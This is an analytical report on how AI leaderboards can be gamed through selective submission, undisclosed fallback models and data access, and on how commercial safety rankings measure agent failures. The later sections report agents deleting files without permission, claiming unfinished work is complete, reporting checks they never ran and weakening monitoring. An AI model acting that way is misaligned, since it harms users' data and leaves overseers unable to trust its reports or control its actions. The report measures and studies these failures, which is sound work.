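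An undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is probably newer because it also covers agents. It no longer mentions developers choosing a system prompt, so Arena may have ended the practice or just stopped describing it. It also limits the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models and requires them to be available worldwide, so a model sold in only one country wouldn't qualify unless its weights were public.

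Removal is also a fairly mild penalty because it comes after the launch publicity. In November 2026 the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index lost first place after three weeks at most, so a two-week wait could cover most of a model's time at the top. A developer that released a weaker model than it had tested might lose its entry only after most people had stopped looking. Meta's experience suggests that embarrassment would probably deter a developer more than removal would.

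### Checking with anonymous accounts

Artificial Analysis uses a "mystery shopper policy" to check whether a private endpoint runs the same model that customers get, Hill-Smith told Latent Space. The firm registers accounts that don't use its web domain, then runs its tests of ability and speed through them. Developers know about the policy but aren't supposed to be able to tell which accounts belong to the firm.

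If a model did much better on the private endpoint than through an anonymous account, the developer might have supplied a stronger version for testing. If only the speed differed, the developer might have given the evaluator's requests priority. Comparing results from the two helps detect both practices and probably deters developers from trying either.

The firm can't confirm a score before the model is available to customers, because it has nothing to compare the score with. By the time it can run the comparison, news reports may have repeated the score.

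Small differences are also hard to detect, though a single point can decide first place. Hill-Smith said the firm repeats its tests often enough to measure the index to within about one point in either direction. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 1.4 points (√2 × 1), so a substitution that changed a score by one point could look like chance.

An anonymous account hides the tester's identity, but a developer could still recognise public test questions and send them to a stronger model. There is no public evidence that any developer does this, but four of the nine tests in the current index use public questions. A developer can also update a hosted model after it passes the check, and anonymous accounts can't protect buyers from that.

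### When the public endpoint isn't one model

An evaluator who buys access like any other customer may still not know which model it is testing. One example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic used classifiers to screen every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal unless they had chosen to send such prompts to Opus.

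Evaluators had to decide how to score these prompts. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable before its launch, found that Opus answered about 8% of the index tasks. It counted those answers as Fable's, and Fable ranked first with a combined score of 64.9.

Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's fallback answers and one that counted refusals as failures. Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th. Each score is correct for some customers. A biology company that hadn't turned on the fallback would learn much more from the lower one.

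Anonymous accounts wouldn't have helped, because the classifiers screened everyone's prompts. Anthropic had also planned to make Fable work less well for people trying to train competing models, without telling them. After researchers objected, it apologised and promised to make any such measures visible, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. An evaluator running a standard set of office tasks would have had little chance of noticing the drop in quality, since it depended on what the user was trying to do.

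### Who decides when a score appears

The ARC Prize Foundation has the clearest publication rules among these intermediaries. *ARC Prize Verified* gives the foundation 30 days to publish a result, starting from the model's public release or, if the model is already public, from the end of the test. Sponsors can't impose a longer embargo, and the foundation promises not to withhold or edit a result at their request.

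If the foundation tested a model in March and the developer released it on 1 June, the score would have to appear by 1 July. The developer could still have up to a month of launch publicity before a bad score appeared. If the developer never released the model, the 30-day period would not start and the score would never have to appear.

The foundation signs confidentiality agreements with developers, largely to protect its own questions. It requires developers to keep no copies of the prompts it sends. In June it declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, the most talked-about model of the month, because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days. Its willingness to give up that score is good evidence that it takes the rule seriously.

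Epoch AI's agreement for FrontierMath instead protected the developer, by requiring Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement. Readers therefore need to know whether a confidentiality agreement covers the test questions, the score or the relationship between the two organisations.

For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI reports results only for models it can test directly, using an empty system prompt and the API's default temperature. This gives developers little control over the setup, which can greatly affect scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in settings. Its description of its methods includes no general rule on early access or embargoes.

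Vals AI doesn't set out such a rule in its methodology either. It keeps its test questions private and often runs models through software it controls, which limits a developer's influence on the result. According to a16z's *Investing in Vals*, Vals also limits the number of runs on its private questions and can produce results within hours of getting access to a model. That speed is convenient for a launch but leaves little time to check that the developer supplied the right version. Vals also licenses a separate set of private questions to companies for their own testing. It has evidence that scores on this set track those on the secret test, so a developer that buys a licence can use the set to prepare for the test.

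Technical rules can also affect publication. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and doesn't publish results that persistent API failures have spoiled. This is fair to models whose hosts have temporary problems. But in principle, a developer could use the rule to stop a disappointing test by letting a private endpoint fail, which no customer would notice.

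None of these published terms gives a developer the right to approve a score. Outside safety testers can face a stricter condition. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company reviews their detailed reports for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

### What a reader can check

The quickest check is to compare the full name on the leaderboard with the name in the developer's price list or download page. A word such as "preview" or "experimental", a date, or an effort setting may indicate a different product. This check would have raised a doubt about Maverick on the first day. Arena sometimes corrects names that are too vague. In March 2026 it added a date to the name of an older version of one of xAI's image models because the plain name now referred to a newer one, and in April it renamed trinity-large to trinity-large-preview.

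Arena's public changelog also records some changes that a model's name doesn't reveal. In August 2026 Arena switched two image models' scores from a hosting company's endpoints to the models' own endpoints. On 12 July it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since 1 July. Arena gave no reason, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model in June, so the version that returned may have behaved differently. Anyone comparing a June score with an August one would need to know about these changes.

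For an early release on Arena, a reader can look up the developer's public promise and count two weeks from the date of the score. A dataset Arena released in April 2026 contains its leaderboard history up to then, so readers can find older entries that later disappeared. The public record described in the policy doesn't include the written confirmations or the private results.

Some evaluators also publish what the model did during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation posts replays of runs on its newest puzzles, labelled with the setup it used. Epoch publishes full logs for many of its tests, though for FrontierMath they cover only ten public questions. A buyer can send a few of the published questions to the model's public endpoint and compare its answers with the published ones. This won't detect a small difference, but it may well reveal a style change as obvious as Maverick's.

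Trying the model on Arena is free, but Arena sometimes removes models from the modes where visitors choose them by name. Even when the model is available there, a buyer should repeat the test through the endpoint their company plans to pay for, using the company's own system prompt.

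## How selective submission inflates a score

Arena asks developers to confirm in writing that an early release is the same model its voters tested, but this doesn't address models that a developer tested and then dropped. A developer can enter ten variants under code names, see all ten scores and release only the variant that did best. This practice, called selective submission, raises scores even when every vote is honest. Readers of the leaderboard see one score and can't tell how many variants the developer tested.

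The main study of selective submission is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh, Nan and colleagues released in April 2025 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They used records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Many of the study's authors work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. Some of the others work at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes the authors' account of how the study began. In 2024, Cohere noticed that its model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private. It asked Arena about this in November and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. As a competitor with a complaint, Cohere has an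 obvious interest in making Arena look bad, but it could also enter test models of its own and read its own logs, which most outsiders can't do.

### Counting the private variants

Arena doesn't list the unreleased models it tests. To find them, Singh and colleagues ran a script that opened 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model to identify itself. Arena discards a battle when a model reveals its identity, and the script voted only for ties, so the search shouldn't have affected the rankings.

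The script found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but only one each from xAI and the small developer Reka. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. The count covered three months shortly before Meta released Llama 4, so another developer might have come first in a different period.

The count is approximate because it relies on the models' own answers about their identity. Nvidia's two test models identified themselves as Llama Nemotron, since Nvidia had built them on Meta's open weights, and some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. A few of the models that identified themselves as Llama could therefore have belonged to another developer. Seven of Meta's 27, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, were identified from between one and four answers each. The count could also be too low, because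 the script missed any variant it never encountered and the researchers couldn't trace another 14 models to a developer. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* doesn't dispute the figure of 27.

The evidence from before 2025 is weaker. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini version took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues doubt that a developer could retake first place so quickly without testing several variants at once. They may be right, but Google could also have had two finished versions ready.

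LMArena disputes the study's claim that it let only a few preferred developers test this way. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, which it says was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

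LMArena is right that the policy was public, but in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier text had presumably left that unclear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and Cohere had submitted none before it began the experiments for this study. Developers can't use an option they don't know about, even if the rules allow it. The comparison with OpenAI and xAI also leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most private variants in the study.

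### Two experiments with Cohere's models

Singh and colleagues could see other developers' code names but not their private scores, so they measured the effect of selection with Cohere's own models. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere had rated as good candidates for release in internal tests. Two of these scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

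LMArena objects that the study left out the confidence intervals. By its figures, the identical copies scored 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (about ±20). LMArena is right that this difference is ordinary statistical noise, since with intervals this wide, two copies of the same model would differ by 15 points or more in over a third of such tests.

But the experiment was about noise. If two copies are equally good and the developer publishes only the higher score, the published score includes some good luck. The overlapping intervals don't weaken this point, because the copies were identical and Singh and colleagues weren't arguing that one was better.

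However, the gain from choosing the better score is smaller than the gap between the two scores. A developer that picked one of the two copies at random would get 1,060.5 on average, so publishing the better result gained 8.5 points. For the two different versions, the gain was 19 points.

### How much of the gain lasts

LMArena and its critics disagree most about the size of the effect. The study says that private testing could raise a score by about 100 points, while LMArena says about 11. A short derivation shows that they were calculating different things.

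Suppose a developer tests N variants of one model. Each score is the average strength of the whole group, plus the variant's true difference from that average, plus noise from the limited number of votes. Call the standard deviation (the typical size) of the true differences v, and that of the noise s. If the two are independent, the scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of √(v² + s²). If both also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best of the N scores will, on average, exceed the group's average by

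c(N) × √(v² + s²)

Here c(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Variants tested (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The winning variant probably came first partly because it was better than the others and partly because it was lucky with its votes. On average, its true advantage accounts for v²/(v² + s²) of the gain. That part lasts, and the rest disappears when enough new voters judge the model.

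Take Meta's 27 variants, and suppose that each had about 1,200 votes. That gives a confidence interval of roughly ±20, so s is about 10. The result then depends on how much the variants really differed:

| True spread (v) | Average gain at launch | Part that lasts | Part that disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (identical variants) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 24 | 52 | 44 | 8 |

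LMArena and its critics roughly agree on how much selective submission inflates a score when the variants are identical. LMArena's estimate of 11 points assumes 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which sets out LMArena's objections to the study's simulation, explains that the tests were of identical submissions, so v was zero. With 3,000 votes, s is about 6.3, and the formula above gives 14 points. An appendix to the first version of the study gives 18 for the same case, using a rougher approximation that is always too high.

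A developer has little reason to test 50 identical copies, though. Variants usually differ in training data or settings, and the developer wants to know which differences voters like. LMArena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as fresh votes arrive is true only of the part caused by noise. If v is 24, most of the gain lasts.

That value comes from Cohere's second experiment. Two scores drawn at random have an average squared difference of 2(v² + s²), so the 38-point gap suggests a total spread, √(v² + s²), of about 27. If s was about 12, as the intervals in the first experiment imply, v was about 24. This estimate is weak because it rests on one pair of models, and the study describes their scores as the extremes, whereas the formula assumes random draws. Meta's variants may also have differed from each other more or less than Cohere's did.

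The same calculation helps settle a contradiction in the first version of the study. According to the main text, testing 10 variants raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, but an appendix gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants. Dividing each gain by c(N) gives a total spread of 65 points for the first and 27 points for the second, so they can't both describe the same simulation. With a spread of 65, the best of 27 variants would typically beat the worst in about four out of five battles, which is hard to believe for versions of one model near the end of its development.

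The 50-point figure is therefore more plausible, and it happens to match the spread in Cohere's experiment. But neither figure was measured on Arena. As LMArena points out, the researchers drew scores from a normal distribution around 1,200 and chose its spread themselves. Singh and colleagues sensibly give no point figure for the simulated gain in the conference abstract and slides.

Selection can also reverse the order of two developers. Suppose developer B's models are 20 points better than developer A's on average. B tests one model, while A tests 27 variants with v and s both equal to 10. A's best score will, on average, be 28 points above A's own average, so A appears to lead B by eight points at launch. Once the luck averages out, A's model is only 14 points above A's average, six points behind B's. The study makes the same argument with a simulation of two model families.

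Luck in a model's private votes affects its new score only if Arena keeps those votes. Suppose a model has 20 points of luck from 1,200 private votes. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes and calculates one score from all 3,200, about 7.5 of the 20 points remain. After 10,000 fresh votes, about two remain. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard in November 2026 with 4,262 votes, so a model can hold first place before it has enough votes to make the effect of a lucky start negligible.

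### A gain in votes and a gain in quality

The lasting part of the gain is real in the sense that the chosen variant will keep winning more battles than the typical rejected one. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its team said that if private testing helps models optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

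Choosing the model that scores best on Arena helps customers whose tastes resemble the voters', but other customers may gain less. As Singh and colleagues explain, a developer near the end of a project often has several candidates that are about equally good overall but better at different tasks. A clear lead on Arena can tip the choice. Suppose one candidate is better with long documents and another has a warmer tone. At the time of the study, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or about four pages, so voters would have noticed the second candidate's tone at once but couldn't have tested the first candidate's strength.

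Suppose the true differences between variants, with spread v, come from two independent sources: general quality, with spread q, and appeal to Arena's voters, with spread a. Then v² = q² + a², and only the share q²/v² of the lasting gain reflects quality. If the two spreads are equal and the lasting gain is 44 points, about 22 points come from better answers and 22 from things like tone and layout. If the variants are equally good, q is zero, and the developer has gained all 44 points by choosing the one voters found most pleasant. Fresh votes can't reveal this, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

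Style control removes only part of a model's appeal to voters. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is an extreme example of a variant suited to them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on evaluators that keep part of their method private, had warned a month earlier that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large q and a are. To estimate them, a researcher would need the Arena scores of all the variants in one group and their results on other tests. Developers have both but haven't published them.

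### Who gets the battles and the prompts

Testing more variants also gives a developer more of Arena's prompts. When Arena calls a model through the developer's own endpoint, the developer receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose open model ran on another company's servers had to ask Arena for the data, and under its policy at the time, Arena offered only 20% of it. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

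By the study's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena had collected about 3 million votes by then, and each battle sends a prompt to two models, so a fifth of the total is more than a million prompts. These figures estimate what developers could have collected, not what they kept or used.

LMArena says the study undercounted open models, giving their share as 8.8% when the official statistics put it at 40.9%. The two figures seem to cover different sets of models. The study separates open-source models, released under permissive licences such as MIT or Apache, from open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, whose licences carry more conditions. The conference slides put the proprietary share of the data at 61.4%. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models leaves 8.9% for open-source ones, close to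 the disputed figure. Open models of both kinds come to 38.6%, so the underlying counts are similar to LMArena's, though a reader who saw only the 8.8% figure could easily have got the wrong impression.

Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On one day in January 2025, an unreleased Google variant appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the script opened (34%). On another day, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the day before, appeared in 34 of 100. The highest daily rate for a Reka model was 3.3%. Each figure is the highest of several small daily samples, so it is inflated in much the same way as the scores the study criticises, but chance can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference.

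LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. New models also need votes before their scores settle. Both reasons are legitimate, but Singh and colleagues found that the rates at which Arena showed models did not match its stated policy. They also found no sign that Arena was using a rule its own researchers had earlier proposed, which chooses the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty the most.

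Extra battles don't by themselves raise a model's score, and Arena's calculation corrects for uneven pairings, but they narrow the model's confidence interval and give its developer more prompts. Those prompts would be of little use if every month's questions were entirely new, and one of Arena's main arguments for live voting is that it brings in new questions. Singh and colleagues looked for repeats in 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January.

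Some of the repeated prompts are presumably greetings and well-known riddles that any developer could guess. Most prompts were new, so a developer couldn't simply memorise the test, but it could learn what visitors tend to ask about. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, for example, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

### Training on Arena's prompts

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, keeping the length and method of training the same. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the versions' training data, and the rest was Cohere's usual training material.

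The researchers then tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected from real conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
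| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms. With 500 prompts, chance can explain only a few percentage points of the difference. Most of the improvement came by the time Arena conversations made up 30% of the training data, so a developer wouldn't need to fill its training data with them to benefit.

LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't support any claim about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to the wording, since the original abstract described the gain as one "on the arena distribution". The NeurIPS abstract says it was on ArenaHard.

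The result is still relevant because Arena's own team designed ArenaHard to predict the leaderboard, and its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, most of which differ in general ability. Training on Arena's conversations could improve a model's ArenaHard score much more than its standing with human voters. If the win rates translated directly into Arena points, the gain would be about 200 points. A leading model would probably gain much less, because its developer already has plenty of conversational data.

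It is also unclear how much of the gain is overfitting, or learning to do well on one test at the expense of wider ability. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test of facts, so it isn't a good way to detect better answers to open-ended questions. The Arena conversations may have been better training data for a chatbot than the material they replaced. A third test, with open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena, would have helped to separate these explanations.

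Developers can also benefit from the conversations without training on them directly. They can use the conversations to decide which subjects need more training data, or to generate similar artificial examples. An outsider would find either practice very hard to detect.

### Models that stop appearing

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles, and its published code listed 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues found that many more had almost stopped appearing. Of 243 public models, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena had retired about 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, either officially or silently.

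The difference in removal rates between the two groups is modest. If Arena had removed open-weight models at the proprietary rate, only about seven more of the 83 would have stayed. The lack of notice is a better reason to complain. The policy let Arena retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer models in the same series existed "and/or" if several developers offered something better at the same price or less. An outsider couldn't tell which condition Arena had applied or whose prices it had used.

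Removing a model can distort the scores if visitors' questions later change. The study simulated four invented models on two kinds of task and withdrew one model halfway through, just as the second kind of task became more common. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed. The simulated change was severe, since one model's chance of beating another fell from 90% on the first kind of task to 20% on the second. But Arena's prompts have also changed. The non-English share rose from about 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that Arena withdrew early was never tested on many of the questions its successors answered.

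In another simulation, the study divided the models into groups that were rarely or never compared with each other. Some of the scores were in the wrong order, as expected with the Bradley-Terry method. Singh and colleagues warn that removals could divide Arena's real models in this way, but they don't show that it has happened. Both problems matter more to someone comparing a 2026 model with one from 2023 than to a buyer choosing among this month's releases.

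### What Arena changed

The study ended with five recommendations. By the policy of 30 April 2026, Arena had adopted parts of two:

| Recommendation | Adopted? | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish every tested variant's score and the number of variants | No | Private results go only to the developer |
| Limit the number of variants per developer | No | Developers may test several, if the site has capacity |
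| Set clear rules for retiring models, applied evenly to open and proprietary ones | Partly | Arena lists retired models publicly, but gives only examples of its reasons |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty the most | No | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| Publish all tests, removals and sampling rates | Partly | The policy promises a public list only for retired models |

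Arena also requires both models to be public in at least 20% of battles. Private tests of unreleased models can therefore make up as much as 80% of them.

The label for preliminary scores was Arena's own idea, not one of the five recommendations. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to use the label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. A developer with exactly ten identical variants would have avoided the label and still gained about 15 points at launch, if s was 10. The 2026 policy closes that gap by applying the label to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release. But it removes the label after "enough" votes instead of 2,000, a threshold outsiders can't check.

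The policy also doesn't say whether the private votes still count after the label is removed. Arena could solve this by calculating the public score only from votes cast after the release. The score would take longer to settle, but it would no longer include any luck from the selection. Developers could still test as many variants as they liked.

A cap on variants would remove less of the advantage than one might expect, because c(N) grows slowly. Five variants give 58% of the gain that 27 do, so Arena would have to allow at most three to remove more than half of the advantage. A large developer might also get around the cap by submitting variants as separate products.

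Publishing the private results would help readers more. Willison asked for a footnote beside the leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. He was disappointed when Arena first responded to the study by saying that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Selection works this way because readers don't see the other scores.

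Suppose such a footnote showed 27 variants with an average score of 1,400, a standard deviation of 14 and a best result of 1,428. If each score had an interval of ±20, noise would explain about half of the variance. A reader could then expect the released model's score to settle at about 1,414. A reader who sees only 1,428 can't make this correction.

Developers would have reasons to object, because some variants are unfinished experiments whose scores could mislead customers or reveal to competitors what a lab is working on. Arena could address much of this objection by publishing the scores without descriptions, and only after the release. It would still risk losing some business, because larger customers pay for more private testing.

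From July 2025, LMArena (now Arena) promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the scores. In its 2026 policy, Arena doesn't repeat that promise and refers instead to releasing "a fraction of the data". It also says that it shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, and it no longer mentions the earlier limit of 20% of the votes. The advantage that Singh and colleagues found in early 2025 may therefore have grown, particularly as Arena has been selling evaluations since September 2025.

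### Selective reporting on other leaderboards

Any test that lets a developer see several results and publish one has the same weakness, whether the results come from different models or different setups. Reiter (2025) describes an example from SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. A user named Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on it and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI had adjusted the setup in a way that might be justifiable but made comparisons with other companies' models meaningless. He also suspects that OpenAI chose changes to the benchmark itself that favoured its models.

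Luck usually affects scores on fixed tests less than scores based on votes. Artificial Analysis gives a one-point margin for its index, so s is roughly half a point. The best of 27 identical variants would then gain about one point on average, which is sometimes enough to take first place. A developer can also run the index's public tests on its own computers as often as it likes and choose the variant that does best, before any intermediary is involved. The advantage from real differences between variants can therefore be just as large as on Arena, and no rule about submissions would prevent it.

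Hidden questions make it harder to inflate a score this way. *Position* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes a bank of test questions that evaluators regularly replace and disclose only after a delay. A developer that chose its variant using old questions would then face new ones, and its luck with the old ones wouldn't carry over. But if it could test all 27 variants on the new questions and withdraw 26 of them, it could again keep only the luckiest score. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to accept only one variant for the final test and publish the result whatever it was.

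## Safety rankings published by commercial evaluators

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its third funding round, Arena published the Arena Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how well they behave. Arena says the index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which users gave an agent real work. A buyer who relies on a misleading safety ranking may let an agent delete files or send messages unsupervised, a risk beyond the money they may lose by relying on a misleading vote ranking.

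### What the Alignment Index counts

According to IT之家, the index covers three kinds of failure: unauthorised actions, which the user didn't ask for; false attributions, which credit a statement or fact to the wrong source; and "deceptive completions", in which the agent claims to have finished work that it hasn't. Arena says even the leading models sometimes delete files without permission or report checks they never made.

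GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 87.9 points:

| Failure | Rate for GPT-6.1 Sol | Approximate number of sessions | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action | 0.89% | 30 | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| False attribution | 1.98% | 66 | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Deceptive completion | 2.34% | 78 | 1.8% to 2.9% |

The last two columns are based on the assumptions that each rate is a share of sessions and that Arena divided the sessions evenly among the models, about 3,300 each. The ranges account for sampling error but not for mistakes in identifying failures.

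Several other OpenAI models ranked near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena's summary lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 together as "among the highest-scoring models", so someone who read only the summary could miss that Opus was five places behind Sol.

The sessions presumably come from Agent Mode, the part of the site where visitors give work to agents. Arena assigns the main model in each of these sessions at random, which is a strength. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post covering 8,600 real transcripts, warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of jobs. If programmers give their hardest jobs to the model they trust most, that model gets more chances to fail. Random assignment prevents this at the start of a session, though a user who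 gets good results may then ask for more.

Arena's rates are at least plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that, in the public part of its data, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. These rates are close to Arena's 2.34%, but the definitions differ, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

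The index also depends on how Arena chose the 90,000 sessions. When Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June, it reported 128,244 sessions in one week, so the index covers less than a week of traffic at that rate. Code writing was the largest task category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. The mix of tasks matters because agents have more chances to delete files when coding and to confuse sources when doing research.

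### From three rates to one score

The three failure rates add up to 5.2%, so subtracting them from 100 would give a score of 94.8 rather than 87.9. Arena must have rescaled the rates, given some failures extra weight, or included another factor, such as the severity of each failure.

The choice can change how the models rank. Suppose a rival to Sol had a rate of 2% for unauthorised action and 1.5% for each of the other failures. The rival's total would be 5.0%, slightly better than Sol's 5.2%. But if unauthorised actions counted three times as much as the other failures, Sol would do better, with 7.0 to the rival's 9.0. A company that gives agents access to its servers would probably prefer the second calculation, while a publisher worried about invented sources might count false attributions more heavily.

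Arena has explained its choice of weights elsewhere. In July it launched a version of its vote rankings that accounts for factual accuracy, after labelling more than 2 million claims from real conversations. Accuracy has a default weight of 25%. Arena says that with this weight an inaccurate model can hardly reach first place, and neither can one that avoids false claims by being useless. Its summary of the Alignment Index gives no weights, so readers should look for them in the full post, and should read the three rates separately in any case.

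### Who checks the judge

Reading 90,000 sessions by hand would be very expensive, so a language model presumably flagged most of the failures. Flagging failures is harder than checking answers against a key. Arena describes "bluffing", in which an agent presents incomplete work as complete when it could have pointed out that part was missing. To recognise this, a judge has to work out what was missing and whether the agent had the information to notice. A false report that a test passed is a mistake if the test program was broken, but deceptive if the agent's own log showed that the test had failed.

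When failures are rare, small errors by the judge can greatly distort the published rate. Suppose a model takes unauthorised action in 0.5% of sessions, and the judge catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions. The published rate would be about 0.9%, close to Sol's, and more than half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. Now suppose a second model behaves equally well but explains its actions less clearly, so the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless sessions. Its published rate would be 1.4%, and it would rank as less safe than the first model only because of how it writes.

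Human reviewers could find the false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged sessions. Missed failures are harder to find because, in this example, only about one unflagged session in 1,000 contains one. Reviewers would have to read thousands of sessions to estimate how many the judge had missed.

The judge's developer also matters. In September, Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. That finding is about choosing between answers, which leaves more room for preference than checking whether files were deleted. Still, anyone comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's would want to know which company developed the judge, and Arena's summary of the index doesn't name the model. A panel of judges from competing developers, like the one Artificial Analysis uses for its office projects, would reduce this bias.

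The *Alignment Leaderboard* from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, tests 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and refusing harmful requests. Prolific compared its automatic judge with 50 human participants and published a correlation of 0.84. This is good evidence that the judge and the participants put answers in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the rates are right, because a judge that was consistently twice as severe as the participants could have the same correlation.

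### Which gaps the numbers support

Even with a perfect judge, 30 failures are too few for a precise comparison. Another model with 3,300 sessions would need an unauthorised-action rate of about 1.4%, or 47 failures, for the difference from Sol's 0.89% to be too large to put down to chance. For deceptive completion, the rate would have to be about 3.1%, compared with Sol's 2.34%. The index can therefore distinguish a careful model from one that fails 50% more often, but it can't reliably distinguish models whose rates differ by 20%.

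Those thresholds suit a buyer who has already chosen two models to compare. Someone who searches the whole table for differences needs a stricter threshold, because 27 models form 351 pairs. Even if all the models were equally safe, about 18 of those pairs would differ by more than the usual 95% margin.

The total score is somewhat more stable than any single rate because it is based on more failures. If it fell in proportion to the sum of the three rates, Sol's 87.9 would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two similar models would have a margin of about 2.5. The true margin depends on how the score weights the three rates. A lead of a point or two is a weak reason to prefer a model, no matter how many places in the ranking it spans.

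A per-session rate is also less useful to buyers who run long sessions, because the average mostly reflects shorter ones. In the week that Arena described in June, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls (actions such as running a command or writing a file). If every call carried the same risk of an unauthorised action by Sol, that risk would be about 0.05%, and about 5% of sessions with 100 calls would include at least one such action. The risk may well rise during a session, as early instructions get further away from the agent's current work. About 8% of the sessions that week ended with at least a million tokens of input. A company that plans to leave agents working overnight needs the failure rate for sessions like those.

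### Why a ranking can miss the worst failures

A count of failures gives a harmless extra edit and a deleted database the same weight unless the evaluator also measures severity. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* draws on 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, collected by the Reward Hacking in the Wild project. A language model sorted the reports by the harm they described. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, 17% involved harm that took real effort to recover from, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm.

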